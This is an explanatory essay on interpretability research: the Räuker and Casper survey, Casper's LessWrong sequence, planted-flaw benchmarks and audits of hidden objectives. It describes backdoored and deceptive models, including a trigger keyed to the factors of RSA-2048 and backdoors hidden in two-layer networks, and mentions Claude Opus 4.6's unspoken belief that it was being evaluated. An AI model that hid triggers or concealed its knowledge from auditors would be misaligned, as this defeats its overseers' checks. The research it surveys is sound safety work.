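*Pando* (2026), another benchmark, includes models that explain their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model questions worked at least as well as every method that looks inside it. When they were false or missing, looking inside worked better, mainly with methods that trace how each part of the input affects the output. This fits the argument that looking inside matters most for a system that conceals what it knows.

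### What can a planted flaw show?

The survey's remedy has worked as a way of measuring tools. Researchers can now count failures that a well-chosen example would once have hidden, and several popular tools have proved less useful than their reputation suggested. It is less clear how well a tool's score on planted flaws predicts its ability to find flaws that nobody planted.

Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, so trojans may be much easier to find than ordinary bugs. They also hesitate to treat failure on their benchmark as strong evidence against a tool, because 12 trojans cannot represent every kind of flaw. That seems right for tools with other purposes, but if a tool is meant to find unknown triggers and misses an easy one, its developers should explain why.

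Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether it matters how a behaviour is planted in a model. A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it. The team planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. If the method didn't matter, tools that examine a model's internals should have found each quirk about equally easily whichever method was used.

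In most comparisons, the quirk was substantially harder to find in the hardest model than in the easiest. Quirks that the researchers had worked into a normal stage of training were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards, and quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. A flaw that arises by accident during normal training is probably more like these cases than like the usual planted flaw, so the usual benchmarks may overstate how well inner tools work. The models were tiny by current standards, though, with about a billion weights each. The ranking of most training methods also changed from one quirk and tool to another, so subtracting a fixed amount from a tool's score can't correct for the way a flaw was planted.

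How much a tool helps also depends on the kind of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases in a clinical setting. All three of its inner tools helped an AI auditor find racial bias, but steering, which alters a model's activations while it answers, lowered recovery of age bias by 0.21. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also uses planted behaviours and acknowledges that it is unclear whether a tool's gains on them carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

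False alarms are another weak point, and a benchmark made up only of flawed models cannot measure them. The agent in AuditBench knew there was something to find and needed only one right guess out of ten. A developer checking a new model has neither advantage. As an invented example, suppose 10 models in 1,000 have a dangerous flaw, and a tool catches 60 per cent of flawed models but also flags 10 per cent of sound ones. Checking all 1,000 would produce 6 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

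Researchers who study real systems avoid the artificiality of planted flaws, but they have no known answer to check their findings against. For example, nobody had planted Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken belief that it was being evaluated, so Anthropic's researchers could not check their finding this way.

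## How does the survey relate to Casper's sequence, and how was it received?

On 9 February 2023, during the conference where the survey appeared, Stephen Casper began a series of posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He planned twelve, one every day or so, and called the survey their prequel. He wrote that the opinions were his own and not necessarily his co-authors'. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), he stated his thesis in terms he called "intentionally baitey", writing that interpretability research "is not very productive and may be on course to stay this way".

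Much of Casper's series repeats the survey's complaints about cherry-picked results, toy models and weak evaluation, and the four links it draws between interpretability and attacks. But the survey addresses everyone who studies neural networks, while Casper singled out the interpretability researchers who worry about AI causing a catastrophe, many of them at places such as Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. He also made several claims that the survey does not.

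### Old ideas under new names

Casper accuses this community of renaming research that already existed. His main example is *superposition*, the community's word for the way concepts share directions in a layer. Other researchers had long worked on *disentanglement*, getting each neuron to respond to a single concept. Anthropic's researchers tried to reduce superposition with the Softmax Linear Unit, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. In May 2023 Casper told Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that people working on disentanglement already knew this trick, called lateral inhibition, and quite a few others.

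Filan replied that Anthropic's researchers had themselves mentioned lateral inhibition, and that one of the original papers on superposition discusses disentanglement. Casper conceded that the researchers probably knew the older work. He was complaining about the wider community, which he said hears a lot about papers from a few labs and little about equally relevant work elsewhere. When Filan asked for examples of neglected work, Casper said he probably didn't have a good answer, then suggested research on synthesising revealing inputs and the work of the Madry Lab at MIT. He was harsher with commenters who defended renaming, telling one that the community's work on superposition had created "generational confusion and insularity".

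Casper shows that the two literatures overlap, but not that anyone missed a result because they were separate. The survey cites a better example than the ones he gave Filan, a proof that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. Sparse autoencoders, which the superposition researchers later adopted, are also unsupervised, and they assume that only a few features are active at once. Anyone who knew the proof would have a reason to test that assumption before trusting the features.

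### Deceptive models as trojans

Casper also defines deception differently from the survey. He argues that, for an engineer, whether a system hides its faults on purpose matters less than whether those faults appear only on inputs that nobody will try during testing. He calls such faults "insidious misalignment". Because they closely resemble trojans, he thinks researchers can learn something about deception from a benchmark of planted triggers. But a model that tells everyone bats are blind, while holding the correct information internally, is deceptive only by the survey's definition, because its false claim does not depend on a rare trigger.

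Casper gave Filan an extreme example, which he credited to Paul Christiano. A model could behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has been able to factor it, and then turn against its users. No tester can write that input. But some neuron or group of neurons inside the model must detect the factors, and a researcher who understood the network's mechanisms might find it.

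His alternative is *latent adversarial training*, which is closely related to the "relaxed" kind that the survey mentions and does not require anyone to understand the network. If h stands for the layers up to some chosen point and g for the rest, training solves

min over weights, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(h(x) + δ), y)

The inner search finds the change δ to the internal activations, of size at most ε, that maximizes the network's error L on an input x with correct output y. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network behaves well despite the change. In Christiano's example, the search only has to switch on the neurons that detect the factors, which it can do without factoring anything.

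Filan objected that almost any output is right in some situation, so a trainer has to tell activations that justify a drastic action from those that don't, which seems to require understanding the mechanism after all. Casper answered that people can often recognise bad behaviour, such as lying, that they could not rule out in advance. In theory they could then filter the outputs, but human judgement is too slow to check every one, so it is better to train the model to be robust. This is a good reason to want the training, but it doesn't settle how to judge an output caused by activations that no real input has produced.

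Filan also questioned how much access to the internals would help. He had heard from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that, in the worst case, somebody can plant a backdoor in a two-layer network that is as hard to find as a difficult graph problem is to solve. Casper assumed that this applied only to investigators who could not see the weights, but Filan said it held even for those who could. Ordinary training may never produce anything so well hidden, but the result means that seeing a network's internals improves an investigator's chance of finding a trigger without guaranteeing success.

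### Is interpretability unique?

The survey and the sequence seem to disagree about whether interpretability can do anything that other methods cannot. Räuker and colleagues credit it with a "unique ability" to let people study a model open-endedly and search for flaws. Casper calls interpretability tools "entirely fungible" with other techniques for describing, evaluating and debugging models. He uses a parable about two researchers trying to fix a racially biased classifier to argue that a difficult or interesting method deserves no more credit than a simple one that works.

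Most of the conflict arises because the survey and Casper's sequence compare interpretability with different things. "Toward Transparent AI" uses the word "unique" in three passages, two of which compare interpretability with standard evaluation, chiefly test sets. Casper compares it with everything an engineer might try, including attacks by a red team. Broad definitions blur the question further. Räuker and co-authors count adversarial and black-box techniques as part of a "diverse interpretability toolbox", and by that standard a red team may already be doing interpretability. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, commented on Casper's opening post that its definition seemed so broad that it was unclear what was *not* interpretability.

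The disagreement is more substantial in the third passage, which is about deception and latent knowledge. "Toward Transparent AI" calls inner methods a "unique approach" because they examine the parts of a network that may process hidden knowledge. Casper denies that mechanistic interpretability is uniquely useful against deception. Yet elsewhere in the series he writes that it and attacks on a network's internals are "uniquely equipped" for the problem, and he told Filan that they were probably the only two approaches that could work. These statements are consistent if the unique advantage is access to the internals, whether or not anybody understands them. Greenblatt made the same distinction in the comments, noting that people can use such access without understanding what a model is thinking. The survey also mentions attacks on internal activations, so "unique" is too strong even by its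 own account.

Later audits mostly support Casper on this. In the audit of 56 language models, the most successful tools did not examine the models' internals. In the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the three teams with access to the training data won, using behavioural attacks and searches of that data as well as sparse autoencoders. However, AI agents that could read activations translated into text have since beaten baseline methods at finding the root of the same model's misbehaviour, without access to its training data.

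Neel Nanda has moved closer to Casper's view. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, Nanda once hoped to fully reverse-engineer AI models but now sees mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. He described the change as a shift from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

### A program inside a small network

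Casper divides mechanistic interpretability into two steps: proposing an algorithm that a network might be running, and testing whether the network runs it. He thinks researchers have made progress on testing but have avoided the difficulty of proposing algorithms by choosing tasks whose algorithms are easy to guess. Proposing an algorithm from a description of the task amounts to writing a program automatically, and proposing one from the weights amounts to translating between programming languages. Computer scientists have found both very hard for decades. Filan objected that an interpretability researcher can use the task, the weights and examples of the network's behaviour together, and could start with modest tools like type checkers, which catch certain errors in code without requiring anyone to understand the whole program. Casper liked the idea but knew of few examples.

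In February 2023 Casper challenged the community with two small networks, each trained on labels from a secret rule. One classified images of handwritten digits, and the other, a single-layer transformer, sorted pairs of numbers into two categories. Participants had to recover each rule as pseudocode and explain how the network implemented it. Casper said that success would be the first time anyone had explained a network's mechanism on a task the researchers had not chosen themselves.

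It took about three months. A team including StefanHex and a colleague named Marius worked on both networks during a hackathon, and Casper confirmed their answer for the digit network. According to *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, the team supported that answer with tests that intervened on the network's internals. The result is evidence against the charge that such methods work only on hand-picked problems. It doesn't answer Casper's criticism about scale, because people did the work by hand on a network small enough to study without a specialised chip.

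In the second part of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, published on 25 May 2023, the team explained how the transformer assigned its labels but did not find the original rule. They argued that finding it would be intractable because the network had never learned it. That is plausible, since the transformer labelled only about 97.5 per cent of unseen pairs correctly. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper counted this as solved "with some reservations". The reservations seem a little unfair. For safety purposes, what a network actually computes matters more than what its trainer intended, and a developer needs to know how the two differ.

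### Should the tools have worked by now?

Casper's opening post asks why engineers don't already have more useful interpretability tools if interpretability is supposed to help make powerful AI safe. Greenblatt replied in the comments that researchers might have a clear plan that needs several components, some of which don't exist yet. Greenblatt was more worried that people were working from a rough idea that this sort of thing must be helpful, and thought this was common. Casper found the first explanation plausible but did not know of anyone who had spelled out such a plan. Nanda suggested Anthropic's work on superposition as an example, since researchers could not properly study circuits in language models until they had dealt with superposition. Lawrence Chan agreed, adding that superposition almost entirely blocks the standard approach of treating each feature as a direction.

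Sparse autoencoders were the main product of that plan, so they offer a way to check it. On 5 May 2024 Casper made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on them, and he scored the paper later that month in *EIS XIII*, which he labelled "Part 13 of 12". He expected the paper to include examples that look convincing to the eye (99 per cent), edits to the model on conveniently chosen targets (95 per cent) and a cherry-picked demonstration of something useful (80 per cent). All three happened. None of seven more demanding things did, such as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods could. He gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it achieved and −p for each thing it did not, where p was his predicted probability:

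(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) − (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = −0.74

Casper concluded that the paper had "underperformed" his expectations. The score is weak evidence for that. His probabilities add up to 3.74, so he expected between three and four of the ten things to happen, and three did. If the predictions were independent, chance alone would typically move the score by about one point in either direction. The list of what was missing is stronger evidence. When a commenter suggested that steering the model with its features was a practical use, Casper answered that nobody had compared steering with other ways of changing a model, or tried it on edits chosen in advance.

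Casper went further and wondered whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. His evidence included a policy memo in which the venture capital firm a16z claimed that the "black box" problem had been solved. Commenters replied that a16z was responsible for that false claim, and that Anthropic's Chris Olah had publicly said many challenges remained. Casper called their points "basically fair", but still thought that sweeping statements about interpretable features helped such misconceptions spread.

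Later in 2024 Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers: assertion, basic science, toy demonstrations, useful engineering and a net benefit for safety. The fourth tier fixes a weakness in the survey's grades of evidence, because it requires a tool to be unique or to compete with other techniques. Casper thought researchers had barely reached it. His best example was a 2023 study of the chess program AlphaZero, whose authors extracted new concepts from the network and taught them to expert players. That is close to the "microscope AI" he and his co-authors had hoped for in the survey.

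The fifth tier reflects a change in Casper's worries. In 2023 he told a commenter that interpretability tools were probably less risky than other alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback. By 2024 he wondered whether he should have worried less about mechanistic interpretability failing and more about what AI companies would do with it if it succeeded. *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* has since grown to 15 posts.

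### How readers used the survey

Nanda gave the best-known forum verdict on the survey in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, from late 2022, where he called it "a decent survey paper on what's up in the rest of interpretability". He put it in the lowest of four priority groups and said he was "pretty meh" about most academic interpretability because he rarely found its insights useful in his own work. He still recommended that readers skim the survey, partly to check whether he was being overconfident.

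Nanda's verdict should not carry much weight, because he admitted that he had "only vaguely skimmed" the survey. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his list had asked why a survey of networks' internal structure belonged to "the rest" of interpretability when the topic sounded so much like mechanistic interpretability, and Nanda called this a fair point. The exchange is a small example of the isolation that Casper complained about a few months later.

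Other readers asked how the authors had managed so many papers. One of the authors replied that the taxonomy helped divide up the work, and that the rest took a lot of effort, several messy Google documents and a website that maps connections between papers. Surveys are normally written this way, but the method does not produce a measured sample of the field.

Later writers use the survey for different purposes. In his list, Nanda treats it as a catalogue to dip into for a specific project. Casper cites it in passing in his opening post, alongside a dataset of 5,199 interpretability papers, to show how large the literature had become. In *EIS XIII* he cites it to support a criticism, as the latest of six works since 2016 to argue that interpretability must prove itself in practical applications. Casper co-wrote the survey, so his two citations are little evidence of its influence on others.

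Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* as the first comprehensive review of mechanistic interpretability, and note that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blogs and lists. Their claim to be first is fair, since the earlier survey gave circuits so little space. In 2025, Casper co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues) alongside some of the people he had been arguing with, including Nanda and several researchers at Anthropic.
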